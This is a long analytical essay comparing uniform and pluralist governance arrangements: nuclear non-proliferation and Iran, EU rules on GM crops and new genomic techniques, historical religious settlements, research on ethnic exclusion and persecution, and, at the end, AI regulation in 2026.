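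Iran may not have been the only obstacle. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia also pushed to delete text on North Korea's weapons, over South Korean objections. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming the Iran dispute hides the draft's own weaknesses. Negotiators had already removed its references to no first use, a successor to New START and human control over nuclear weapons. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and members will next review it in 2031.

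Iran is the more serious test. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in its nuclear facilities almost daily. Then Israel and the United States bombed several of the facilities, and Iran shut the inspectors out. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA can no longer account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The uranium was enriched to as much as 60%, so it contained up to 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. After further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs, at the IAEA's figure of 25 kg each.

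The agency reported in November that it could not rule out diversion, but it did not find that diversion had taken place. Its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access for inspectors and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

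Iran could also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests (UA.News, *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*). A senior lawmaker said in late November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal bill once the state decided on it (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

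Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its power reactor before anyone bombed the country, so this may not be the backlash it looks like. A supporter of the strikes could argue that inspectors had only documented Iran's progress toward a bomb, though an opponent could answer that the inspectors had at least told the world where the uranium was.

Also on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) reports. They also pledged to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026), but that pledge does not replace the limits that lapsed in February.

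### When one defector can do great harm

Baruch was right that a ban without checks would not be enough. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies equally to all its members but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a germ-weapons programme that it hid for nearly two decades.

He was wrong to think that safety required a single owner. Without a world authority, inspections of nationally owned plants have kept the number of nuclear-armed states far below what people feared, though it has risen above five. North Korea has had the bomb for two decades and has not used it, probably because its rulers expect they would not survive the retaliation. This kind of deterrence works against a government with a territory and a capital, but offers little protection against a terrorist group that has neither.

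Bomb material is also unusually easy to control. Producing it takes rare ore, large plants and years of work, and inspectors can weigh it. The Tokugawa had a similar advantage when they confined gunsmiths to a few towns. Biological weapons are harder to police because a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample. Anyone who wants central control of AI because a single destructive actor could cause a catastrophe should consider whether AI is more like bomb material or biological weapons.

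Detection also achieves little when nobody is willing to act on it. Inspectors caught North Korea cheating 14 years before its first nuclear test. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but feared a war that could have devastated Seoul, so it negotiated a freeze that lasted until 2002. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes have not always been safer afterwards. Libya's ruler abandoned his programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

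## Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. The European Union (EU) began with one set of rules for growing and selling them in all its member states, but in 2015 it returned the decision about growing them to each state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the opposite change, adding one common rule to separate national policies.

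People feared GM maize less than nuclear weapons, but the dispute over it was still bitter. GM seed reached Europe in the mid-1990s, just as the scandal over "mad cow disease" was destroying trust in official assurances about food. Many people also disliked GM crops for reasons unrelated to health, such as concern about the power of seed companies or the survival of organic farms. Hungary's 2011 constitution promises agriculture free of GM organisms.

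### One authorisation for every country

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which replaced a similar 1990 law, a company that wanted to sell GM seed applied to the authority of one member state. That authority assessed the risks and sent its report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which passed it to the other governments. If none objected, the authority could approve the seed for the whole EU. If any objected, the member states had to decide together, according to the Hungarian government. From April 2004, companies could also apply through a central procedure, in which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed the risks.

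Once a seed was approved, no country could stop it from circulating, according to a summary of the directive by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The only exception was a safeguard clause for countries with new evidence of a risk to health or the environment. This uniformity protected the single market, a concern that also motivated the EU's common law on AI.

Governments needed a qualified majority, which gives populous countries more weight, to make a common decision. They often failed to reach one either for or against, and the Commission then had to decide alone. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, describes a case in which governments deadlocked over importing four GM soybeans and the Commission approved them within a month.

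The Commission was much more reluctant to approve crops for growing in Europe. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, but their votes fell short of the majority needed to reject it. The Commission could then have approved it but never did.

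These rules gave governments a strong reason to obstruct. A government that did not want GM maize grown in its country could be sure of keeping it out only by blocking it across the EU. It also had to object on safety grounds, even if its real worry was the future of small farms.

### The moratorium and the trade dispute

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products, and approvals stopped. Several countries also used the safeguard clause to ban crops that the EU had already approved.

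The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. According to the WTO's summary (2006), its panel found that the EU had applied a "general de facto moratorium" from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The EU had never formally adopted a moratorium. Agence Europe (2006), a Brussels news agency, dates the complainants' alleged moratorium from 1998 to 2004. According to InforMEA, a UN database on environmental law, the panel blamed the moratorium on the actions and omissions of five member states, the Commission or both.

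Each side claimed to have won. The US trade representative's office (USTR) announced that the panel had upheld the central American claims. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* counters that the panel found only "undue delay" on the general moratorium and dismissed all other claims about it. Telos' *GMO’s, WTO and the EU* supports this narrower reading, noting that the panel did not treat the moratorium as a health measure. The panel made no recommendation about the moratorium because approvals had resumed in 2004, and it did not rule on whether GM crops are safe.

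The panel judged the national bans more harshly. USTR lists bans by Austria, Luxembourg, France, Italy, Greece and Germany. The panel found that scientists had enough evidence to assess the risks of the banned products properly, so these countries could not claim to be waiting for better information.

The bans continued after the ruling. In March 2009 the Commission asked the member states to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans on MON810, a maize that produces a protein toxic to an insect pest, the European corn borer. Twenty-two of the 27 governments voted against the proposal. Some of them had no ban of their own but did not think the EU should force a crop on a country that did not want it.

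### Two ways to opt out

*Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) separated the safety assessment of genetically modified crops from the decision to allow their cultivation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) still assesses safety for the whole EU, but a national government may now ban the cultivation of an approved crop, provided the ban does not contradict EFSA's assessment of environmental risk.

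When a company applies to sell a new GM maize, a national government that does not want it has 45 days after EFSA's opinion to ask for its territory to be left out. The government need not give a reason (CMS Law-Now, 2015). The company then has 30 days to refuse. If it does not reply, the authorisation will not cover that country.

If the company refuses, the government can still impose its own ban once the EU has approved the maize. For this ban, the government must give "compelling grounds", which can include land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, or keeping GM material out of other products. It can cite public policy only together with another ground. It must send a draft of the ban to the Commission and wait 75 days, during which farmers may not plant the maize. The Commission can comment but has no veto. The ban must be proportionate and must not discriminate, and the company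 can challenge it in court.

*Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs*, from the National Farmers' Union of England and Wales, calls this a "double-lock". While governments were negotiating an earlier draft, Greens/EFA objected that the first route gave biotech companies too much influence and that the second might not survive a WTO challenge. Other critics feared that national bans would break up the single market.

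Governments had until 3 October 2015 to use the first route for existing authorisations and pending applications. Nineteen of the 28 did, according to Down To Earth's *'New GMO directive provides necessary legal framework to complex issue'*. Seventeen acted for their whole country, although Germany exempted research. Denmark and Luxembourg, also among the seventeen, named only the four crops on which EFSA had already given an opinion. Belgium acted only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to The Conversation, the requests covered MON810, the one GM crop then authorised for cultivation, and eight pending applications. The companies did not object, so these governments did not have to defend a ban.

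The resulting pluralism lets a country forbid a crop that the EU has approved, but not allow one that the EU has not approved. Romania planted more than 100,000 hectares of GM soya in 2006, but its farmers had to stop when it joined the EU the following year because the EU had not approved that soya for cultivation.

### Before and after 2015

| Measure | Before the opt-out | After the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
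| New crops authorised for cultivation | Several in the 1990s, then only the Amflora potato in 2010, until a court annulled its approval in 2013 | None |
| Area of GM maize | About 150,000 hectares in 2013 | About 117,000 hectares in 2015, 130,000 in 2017 and 100,000 in 2021 |
| Countries planting it | Five in 2014 | Five in 2015, and only Spain and Portugal from 2017 |
| Basis of national bans | Claimed risks to health or the environment | Mostly requests that needed no reasons |
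| Disputes | A WTO case, votes on national bans, lawsuits in French, Italian and EU courts | Fewer, with some litigation left over from Italy's earlier ban |

Only Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania grew GM maize in 2015, and none of them opted out, so the opt-out did not directly end cultivation anywhere. France had stopped growing it in 2008 and Germany in 2009, under their earlier bans. Czech, Slovak and Romanian farmers gave it up after 2015, partly because buyers did not want it and the paperwork was burdensome, although their governments still allowed it. In Spain it remained popular where corn borers were a serious pest.

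The lawsuits became less common. France's highest administrative court had struck down the government's bans on MON810 in 2011 and 2013 for lack of evidence, and each time the government looked for another way to keep the maize out. In Italy, the farmer Giorgio Fidenato defied a 2013 emergency ban by planting MON810. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2017, holding that a country could not use emergency powers without evidence of a serious risk. By then Italy had opted out under the new directive, which required no such evidence. Fidenato kept planting and contested the penalties.

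The opt-out did not fix the authorisation procedure. The EU's lawmakers had expected governments that could opt out for their own territory to stop blocking authorisations for everyone else, and they wrote in the directive that this was likely to improve the process. In 2017 governments voted on authorising 1507 and another insect-resistant maize and on renewing MON810's authorisation, and again reached no qualified majority for or against. Several governments that had opted out still voted against.

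### Did the opt-out settle the conflict?

Supporters think the directive settled the dispute. In the Council of the EU's *Council Press Release, 2 March 2015* (2015), Latvia's agriculture minister, who was President of the Council when it adopted the directive, said it gave countries "freedom of choice" and respected the wishes of citizens and farmers. The directive also let governments be more honest about their reasons. A minister who wanted to protect organic farming could say so, or give no reason, without having to find a study showing environmental harm.

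The opposing view is that the conflict ended because one side won. On this view, the directive made it easy to close most of Europe to a useful technology and gave companies and scientists little reason to work there. A company with a new crop could now expect to sell the seed in only about a third of the member states.

The opt-out probably did not cause most of the damage to research, because the decline came earlier, under the uniform rule. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, and in 2013 Monsanto announced that it was withdrawing most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. Notifications of field trials fell from roughly a hundred in 2009 to around a dozen by 2014. Activists contributed by destroying trials, including one of GM grapevines at a French public institute in 2010. Verfassungsblog's *New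 Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) describes the rules of Directive 2001/18 as "investment-choking", and those rules still apply to every GM crop in the countries that did not opt out.

The opt-out therefore mostly made an existing division legal. It ended much of the fighting over national bans and affected few farmers, since few in the excluded territories were trying to plant GM maize. But it did not change the common approval procedure, which had kept new crops out of Spain as well as Austria. Only a crop that many farmers wanted would really test the arrangement, and no such crop has passed the procedure.

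The member states also kept a common policy on imports, so a country that bans the growing of GM crops can still feed them to its cattle. Livestock farmers depend heavily on foreign soya, much of it GM. According to an undated EUbusiness article, imported soya and soymeal met more than 60% of the EU's need for vegetable protein for cattle. In April 2015 the Commission proposed letting countries ban the use of GM food and feed too. The European Parliament rejected this by 577 votes to 75, largely because border controls on animal feed would have disrupted the single market.

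### Pollen, seed and honey

A country that bans the planting of genetically modified crops can still receive their pollen from fields across the border. Maize pollen is heavy and most of it lands within a few tens of metres, though wind carries some much further. Oilseed rape is harder to contain, because bees spread its pollen, it can cross with wild relatives and its seeds survive in the soil for years.

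EU rules tolerate a small amount of mixing. Food and feed need no GM label if each ingredient contains no more than 0.9% of an authorised GM crop and the presence was accidental or technically unavoidable. Suppose a farmer grows ordinary maize beside a GM field. A tenth of the harvest comes from the strip nearest the GM field, where 4% of the grain is GM, and the figure for the rest is 0.2%. If the farmer mixes the whole harvest, the GM share is:

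0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58%

A buyer who accepts no more than 0.1% GM content will refuse the maize, even though it needs no label. The farmer who grew it broke no rule but bears a cost imposed by the neighbouring farmer.

Governments deal with this through coexistence rules, which usually require a minimum distance between GM and other fields. Portugal requires 200 metres from conventional maize and 300 metres from organic maize, though in some cases farmers can plant rows of ordinary maize instead. These distances matter far more where farms are small, and a strict rule there can have the same effect as a ban. For example, a square one-hectare GM field needs about 40 hectares of surrounding land free of organic maize to keep 300 metres away on every side.

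Since April 2017, the European Union's directive has required countries that grow GM crops to take measures in border areas to keep GM material out of neighbours that ban those crops, unless geography makes this unnecessary. The rule has been easy to meet so far, because Spain grows most of the EU's GM maize and the Pyrenees separate it from France.

Seed can spread GM material much further than wind does. In 2000 the seed company Advanta disclosed that conventional oilseed rape seed it had imported from Canada contained a small amount of GM seed that the EU had not approved for cultivation. Farmers in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden had already sown it. The likely source was pollen from GM fields near the Canadian seed farms. The 0.9% tolerance does not apply to seed, because even a trace of GM seed can multiply once it is sown.

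In 2011 the Court of Justice sided with a Bavarian beekeeper who had found MON810 pollen in his hives, and ruled that honey containing it needed authorisation as GM food. The ruling made honey from countries that grew many GM crops a legal risk for importers. In 2014 the EU changed its definition of honey so that pollen no longer counted as an ingredient.

### New genomic techniques

Since the 2001 directive, scientists have developed more precise methods, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM rules. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories.

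Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, nearly all the GM rules stop applying to it, including the national opt-out. Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticides cannot qualify. Category 2 covers the other plants made with these techniques. They still need authorisation, and member states can still ban their cultivation. Plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with stay under the old rules, including the opt-out.

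The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then these plants remain under the existing GM rules. The Commission collected comments on the detailed rules until 28 September 2026 and still has to adopt them.

Governments had argued over the law for more than two years. Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* reports that the 18 countries that supported the agreed text had about 66% of the EU's population. Approval required at least 65%, so losing one medium-sized supporter could have blocked it.

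A practical argument against allowing an opt-out for category 1 is that laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same mutation, so inspectors enforcing a national ban would have to rely on paperwork. The law therefore requires seed sellers to label category 1 seed, and a public database will list the approved plants. This should help farmers who want to avoid them, but The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* notes that the labels apply to seed bags and other reproductive material, so shoppers will not see them on bread or vegetables.

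Organic farmers may not use plants of either category, though they will not lose their organic status if the presence of category 1 material is unavoidable. The European Union's regulation also lets governments take measures against such mixing, particularly on islands, but it gives them no general right to ban the cultivation of category 1 crops. From July 2028 this limit will also apply to Hungary, despite the commitment on GM farming in its constitution.

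## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares seventeen arrangements, covering both forced homogenisation and pluralism.

| Arrangement | Who set which rule | How long it held | Cost in coercion | What ended or changed it | Were errors corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace of Augsburg | Emperor and princes: each prince chose Catholicism or Lutheranism | 63 years (1555–1618) | Moderate: subjects conformed or left | Disputed clauses, then war | No |
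| Edict of Nantes | French crown: limited Protestant worship | 87 years (1598–1685) | Low, apart from the wars of the 1620s | Louis XIV revoked it | Partly, in 1629 |
| Edict of Restitution | Emperor: Protestants must return church property | 6 years (1629–1635) | Very high | Foreign armies and Protestant resistance | Yes, under military pressure |
| Ban on French Protestantism | French crown: Catholic worship only | 102 years (1685–1787) | High | A royal edict | After a century |
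| Westphalian religious rules | Treaty parties: rights as they stood in 1624 | About 155 years (1648–1803) | Low, except in the Habsburg lands | Pressure from Napoleon's France | In single disputes, rarely in the rules |
| Index of Prohibited Books | Popes: no heretical books | 407 years (1559–1966), with weak enforcement after about 1750 | Few deaths, much lost scholarship | States stopped enforcing it | Quickly in medicine, slowly in astronomy |
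| Ban on Christianity in Japan | Shogunate: registration with a Buddhist temple | 259 years (1614–1873) | High until about 1650, then moderate | Pressure at home and abroad | No |
| Weapons controls in Japan | Shogunate: licensed guns, lords' families as hostages | More than 200 years | Moderate | American warships | In small matters |
| American bans on German | State legislatures: no German in elementary schools | 4 years (1919–1923) | Low | The Supreme Court | Yes |
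| French-only schooling | French state: lessons in French | From the 1880s | Moderate: teachers shamed pupils | Some regional-language schools since the 1970s | Late |
| Canada's residential schools | Government and churches: Indigenous children must assimilate | More than a century | Very high | Gradual closure | Very late |
| Ottoman communities | Sultans: separate clergy and family law, lower rank | More than four centuries | Moderate, then genocide | Nationalism and foreign intervention | In local disputes, too late on rank |
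| Lebanon's National Pact | Sectarian leaders: fixed shares of power | 32 years (1943–1975) | Low, then a long civil war | A regional conflict | No |
| Swiss federation | Cantons: local control of schools and churches | Since 1848 | Low | Still in force | Yes, often slowly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Member states: no new nuclear powers | Since 1970 | Low for most members | Still in force, under strain | Partly, after Iraq |
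| Single EU approval of GM seed | EU: one decision for all members | 25 years (1990–2015) | Very low | The national opt-out | Yes, in part |
| EU opt-out on GM crops | EU: each country may ban planting | Since 2015 | Very low | Still in force | Not in the approval procedure |

Neither imposed uniformity nor pluralism has consistently lasted longer. The American bans on German lasted four years and the Index lasted four centuries. Among the pluralist arrangements that have ended, Lebanon's lasted 32 years and the Ottoman Empire's lasted more than four centuries.

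The cases differ more in when the harm occurred. Imposed uniformity usually did its damage while it was in force, as in Canada's schools. Several pluralist arrangements did little harm for decades and then ended in war or mass killing. Pluralism therefore looks better than imposition if we compare ordinary years, but worse if we compare how the arrangements ended.

### Five possible explanations

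Being able to leave or publish abroad did more to preserve alternatives than to end bad rules. Galileo's readers could buy a Dutch edition long before Rome changed its rule. About 200,000 Huguenots left France, but the French ban on Protestantism still lasted a century. Emigration may even have helped the king, because many of the people most likely to resist had gone. Japan does fit the expectation that coercion should be harder to sustain when people can leave, since almost nobody could get out and the ban on Christianity lasted 259 years.

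Thin rules ought to provoke less resistance than thick ones. The Huguenots mostly stayed loyal after Louis XIII took only their fortresses, but some revolted after Louis XIV banned their worship. The EU's single approval for GM seed is a counterexample. It covered one kind of product, yet governments fought over it for more than fifteen years, partly because some of them saw it as a decision about what farming should be. People who live under a rule can see it as thicker than its writers do.

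Verification also has a mixed record. It helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty because inspectors can weigh plutonium, but detecting North Korea's violations did not stop it from building a bomb. Japan enforced its ban on Christianity for centuries by checking outward behaviour, even though officials could not see what families believed.

Danger to others, the usual argument for central control, helps explain why states accepted a common rule on nuclear weapons but let each country decide whether to plant GM maize. But the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when the danger was just as obvious. States may want control and still distrust whoever would exercise it. Rulers also exaggerate threats, as the Tokugawa did with Christians. The Ottoman government presented the deportation of the Armenians as a wartime security measure.

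Lebanon and Switzerland suggest that power-sharing lasts longer when people can renegotiate the shares. Lebanon's ratio stayed fixed, whereas Swiss parties adjusted their formula. But the Westphalian settlement, which had armed guarantors, lasted even though it froze religious rights as they stood in 1624.

Foreign support is not one of the five conditions, but it affected many of the cases, protecting German Protestants and endangering the Armenians.

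Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only 17 rows, several of them from the same country. Studies with larger samples can test some of these ideas more carefully.

### Political exclusion and rebellion

In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) drew on nearly a hundred experts to record which ethnic groups had a share of executive power in 155 countries each year from 1946 to 2005. They counted fighting between the government and an armed organisation as a conflict if it killed at least 25 people in a year. Each observation is one group in one year.

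| Position of the group | Observations | Conflicts begun | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared independence | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

The table omits groups that dominated the government, which by definition could not rebel against it. The published comparison of raw rates includes them, which makes excluded groups look almost three times as likely to fight as groups in power (0.66% a year against 0.23%). Without the dominant groups, the ratio is two to one. It rises to about three to one when Cederman and colleagues adjust for differences such as group size, national income and earlier conflicts.

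Most excluded groups never rebel. If their risk of rebelling stayed at 0.66% a year, about 18% would rebel within 30 years, compared with about 9% of groups that share power.

Losing power had an even larger effect than lacking it. Groups that had lost status in the previous two years were about five times as likely to fight. This complicates the case for renegotiating shares of power, because a fairer share for one group usually means a smaller one for another. In Togo in 1991, President Eyadéma agreed under pressure to share power, but later that year he and his allies in the army launched a coup.

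Regional autonomy has the lowest rate in the table, but the table supports pluralism less than this suggests, because the rate excludes groups once their region's leaders declare independence. Those groups are counted in the bottom row, where every group fought at some point. Combining the two rows gives a rate of 0.54%, close to that of powerless groups. The combined rate probably overstates the risk of autonomy, since some separatist governments never had lawful autonomy.

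The main doubt is whether exclusion causes rebellion, since governments may exclude the groups they already expect to rebel. This is close to Mylonas's argument about minorities with hostile foreign backers. Cederman and colleagues recorded each group's status before the fighting started, so exclusion could not have been a punishment for that conflict, though it could still have been a precaution. They also found a similar effect when they compared groups within the same country, so the result does not just reflect differences between stable and unstable countries. However, that comparison leaves out every country that had no ethnic conflict.

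The definition of conflict also excludes massacres, genocides and pogroms. A country whose government terrorises a minority into silence therefore counts as peaceful.

Including everyone has risks too. In a companion study of whole countries, Wimmer, Cederman and Min found that violent infighting became more likely when many competing elites shared power in a segmented state, although highly diverse societies were not more prone to conflict in general. The group-level study lists Shia participation in Lebanon's civil war as a possible result of under-representation. But it has only 27 conflicts involving groups that shared power, so its findings about these conflicts could change if a few cases were coded differently.

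### Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition

Counting rebellions misses harm that people endure quietly. The Spanish Inquisition operated from 1478 to 1834, averaged about 380 trials a year and executed only a small proportion of the people it investigated. *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) looked for lasting damage in the places where the Inquisition was most active.

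"The long-run effects of religious persecution: Evidence from the Spanish Inquisition" uses 67,521 trial records, about half of the estimated total. For each modern municipality, it calculates the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one local person. It estimates incomes mainly from satellite measurements of light at night, because official figures cover only 36% of municipalities.

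Places with more persecution are poorer today, with about €330 less annual income per person for each standard deviation increase in persecution. The share of people with higher education, which averages 47.5%, would be 2.7 percentage points lower in a municipality with trials in half of all years than in one with no trials. Residents of places with more persecution also attend church more and trust other people slightly less. Drelichman and colleagues estimate that Spain's national income would be 4.1% higher if the Inquisition had never existed. An earlier study, *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition* (Vidal-Robert, 2014), associated every additional thousand trials with 3% to 5% lower urbanisation.

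The 2021 study checked whether the Inquisition had targeted places that were already poor, using hospitals as a sign of early wealth because most of those in the sample dated from the early sixteenth century. Persecution was five times as intense in places with a hospital. Controlling for hospitals reduced the estimated effect of persecution on income by a third but did not remove it.

Town size could also explain a link between trials and poverty. A town that was large in 1528 would have had more trials because it had more people, and it might be poor today because it later declined. When Drelichman and colleagues matched places on their population both in 1528 and today, the effect on income was slightly larger. But rich Castilian towns may have declined for other reasons, such as the collapse of their cloth industry.

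The findings on education and trust are weaker. The education result loses statistical significance in the full model when the measure is the number of trials instead of the number of years with a trial. The model of trust explains only 5% of the variation between municipalities. Drelichman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot strictly prove causation. Their national figure also adds up local differences, which assumes that no business that left a persecuted town moved elsewhere in Spain.

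The evidence suggests that a system of coercion can do lasting harm even if it lasts for centuries and tries few people in any one year. Duration is a poor measure of success, because by that measure the Inquisition would be one of the most successful institutions in European history.

### Does security come before tolerance?

A defender of dominance could accept all these findings but argue that peace causes tolerance rather than the reverse, because secure governments can include minorities and tolerate dissent at little risk to themselves.

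The political scientist A. F. K. Organski made an international version of this argument in 1958. He argued that peace is most likely when one state is much stronger than its challengers, because weaker states avoid wars they expect to lose. The great powers did not fight one another in the two decades after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. Within countries, the Tokugawa peace and the disarming of the Huguenots fit this pattern.

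*Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, the opening chapter of Johnson and Koyama's *Persecution and Toleration* (2019), explains how state power could lead to religious freedom. Medieval rulers had few officials and little tax revenue. They relied on religious authorities for legitimacy and governed through identity rules, which treat people differently according to religion or status. Around 1600, for example, the Jews of Frankfurt had to live on a single street twelve feet wide, but they had their own laws and leaders.

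Johnson and Koyama call this conditional toleration. It was cheap, so rulers had little reason to build an administration that could govern everyone directly, and without one they had to keep using identity rules. The protection it gave was fragile. In 1614, rioters temporarily drove the Jews out of Frankfurt.

Wars became more expensive after 1500, so rulers needed more taxes. To collect them, they hired officials and standardised their laws. General rules, which apply to people whatever their religion, gradually replaced identity rules, and persecution declined as a by-product. But rulers who still depended on religion for legitimacy sometimes persecuted more as they built up their states.

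General rules could also be a form of assimilation. In 1782 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II gave Jews civic rights but required them to attend secular schools and learn German, and later to adopt family names. His reforms reduced discrimination while taking away much of the community's control over its own affairs, so they do not fit neatly under either pluralism or forced homogenisation.

The best quantitative evidence for this theory is in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2017). The paper compares 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 with growing-season temperatures, since cold years damaged harvests. A temperature drop of one standard deviation over the previous five years raised the probability of a persecution by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 2%. The effect was strongest in weak states. A VoxEU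 column on the research adds that persecutions declined before modern economic growth or democracy began, so neither can have started the decline.

The study gives good evidence that hardship caused persecution, because persecution does not change the weather. Its evidence that strong states prevented persecution is less convincing, because strong states differed from weak ones in many other ways. The economist James Robinson makes a similar objection to the wider theory in Cato Unbound's *The Perks and Perils of Having a State-Run Church* (2019). He argues that the effect of state capacity is hard to separate from everything else that was distinctive about Europe.

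A reply in Cato Unbound (2019) questions the idea of state capacity itself, because a state also needs power to enforce identity rules. Japan's temple registration supports this objection, since only a capable state could have run it. *Religion and Discrimination* (Iyer, 2020) raises the case of modern India, where a 2019 law offers citizenship to non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries.

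The timing of persecution also suggests that security does not reliably make rulers tolerant. Ferdinand II and Louis XIV both acted against Protestants from positions of strength, while Joseph II, also an absolute ruler, relaxed restrictions. Whether a secure ruler is tolerant therefore depends a good deal on what that ruler wants.

Dominance by one state has a similar problem. American power after 1991 did not prevent the genocide in Rwanda or the wars in Congo. Large imbalances of power also made the Mongol and European colonial conquests easier. The absence of war between great powers during two decades of American dominance was a benefit, but that period is too short to show that dominance caused it, and nuclear weapons could also explain it.

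The two readings are partly compatible. Cederman and colleagues' comparison within countries suggests that exclusion makes rebellion more likely even under the same government. The weather study suggests that insecurity makes persecution more likely. A government could therefore exclude a minority because it fears a rebellion, and thereby make one more likely. To measure each effect separately, researchers would need cases in which groups gained or lost power for reasons unrelated to the threat they posed, and neither study has them.

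The history of state-building gives limited support to the idea of a single power dominating the world. In Johnson and Koyama's account, rulers built capable states because they had to compete in war, and states that failed to do so lost out. Iyer compares this account with two other theories. Walter Scheidel attributes Europe's later growth to competition among states after the fall of Rome, while Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on state and society growing stronger together. All three theories involve pressure that no single ruler controlled. They offer evidence that a strong authority can keep order within its borders, but not that it would govern well without rivals.

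## AI in 2026: who sets the rules and how alike the systems are

AI governance in late 2026 is polycentric, though nobody planned it. The European Union, several American states, the US federal government and China each have their own rules, with few in common. Most of the Western rules impose limited safety duties. China goes much further and regulates the values that models express, and the US government does something similar for the models it buys.

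### Safety duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies in every member state, with no national opt-out like the one for GM crops. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies that build general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

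The heaviest duties, including risk management and human oversight, fall on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act is detailed, but it mostly does not specify which political or moral views a model's output should reflect.

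The United States has no comparable federal law. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Even limited rules need enforcement. New York City has required bias audits of hiring algorithms since 2023, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this discretion has limited the law's effect.

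Some politicians in Washington want to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funds from states that had them, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Supporters of an override argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down in their race with China. Opponents reply that it would leave a gap, because there is no federal safety law to replace the state ones. Uniformity would then reduce the number of rules, unlike in the EU, where it increased them.

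On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

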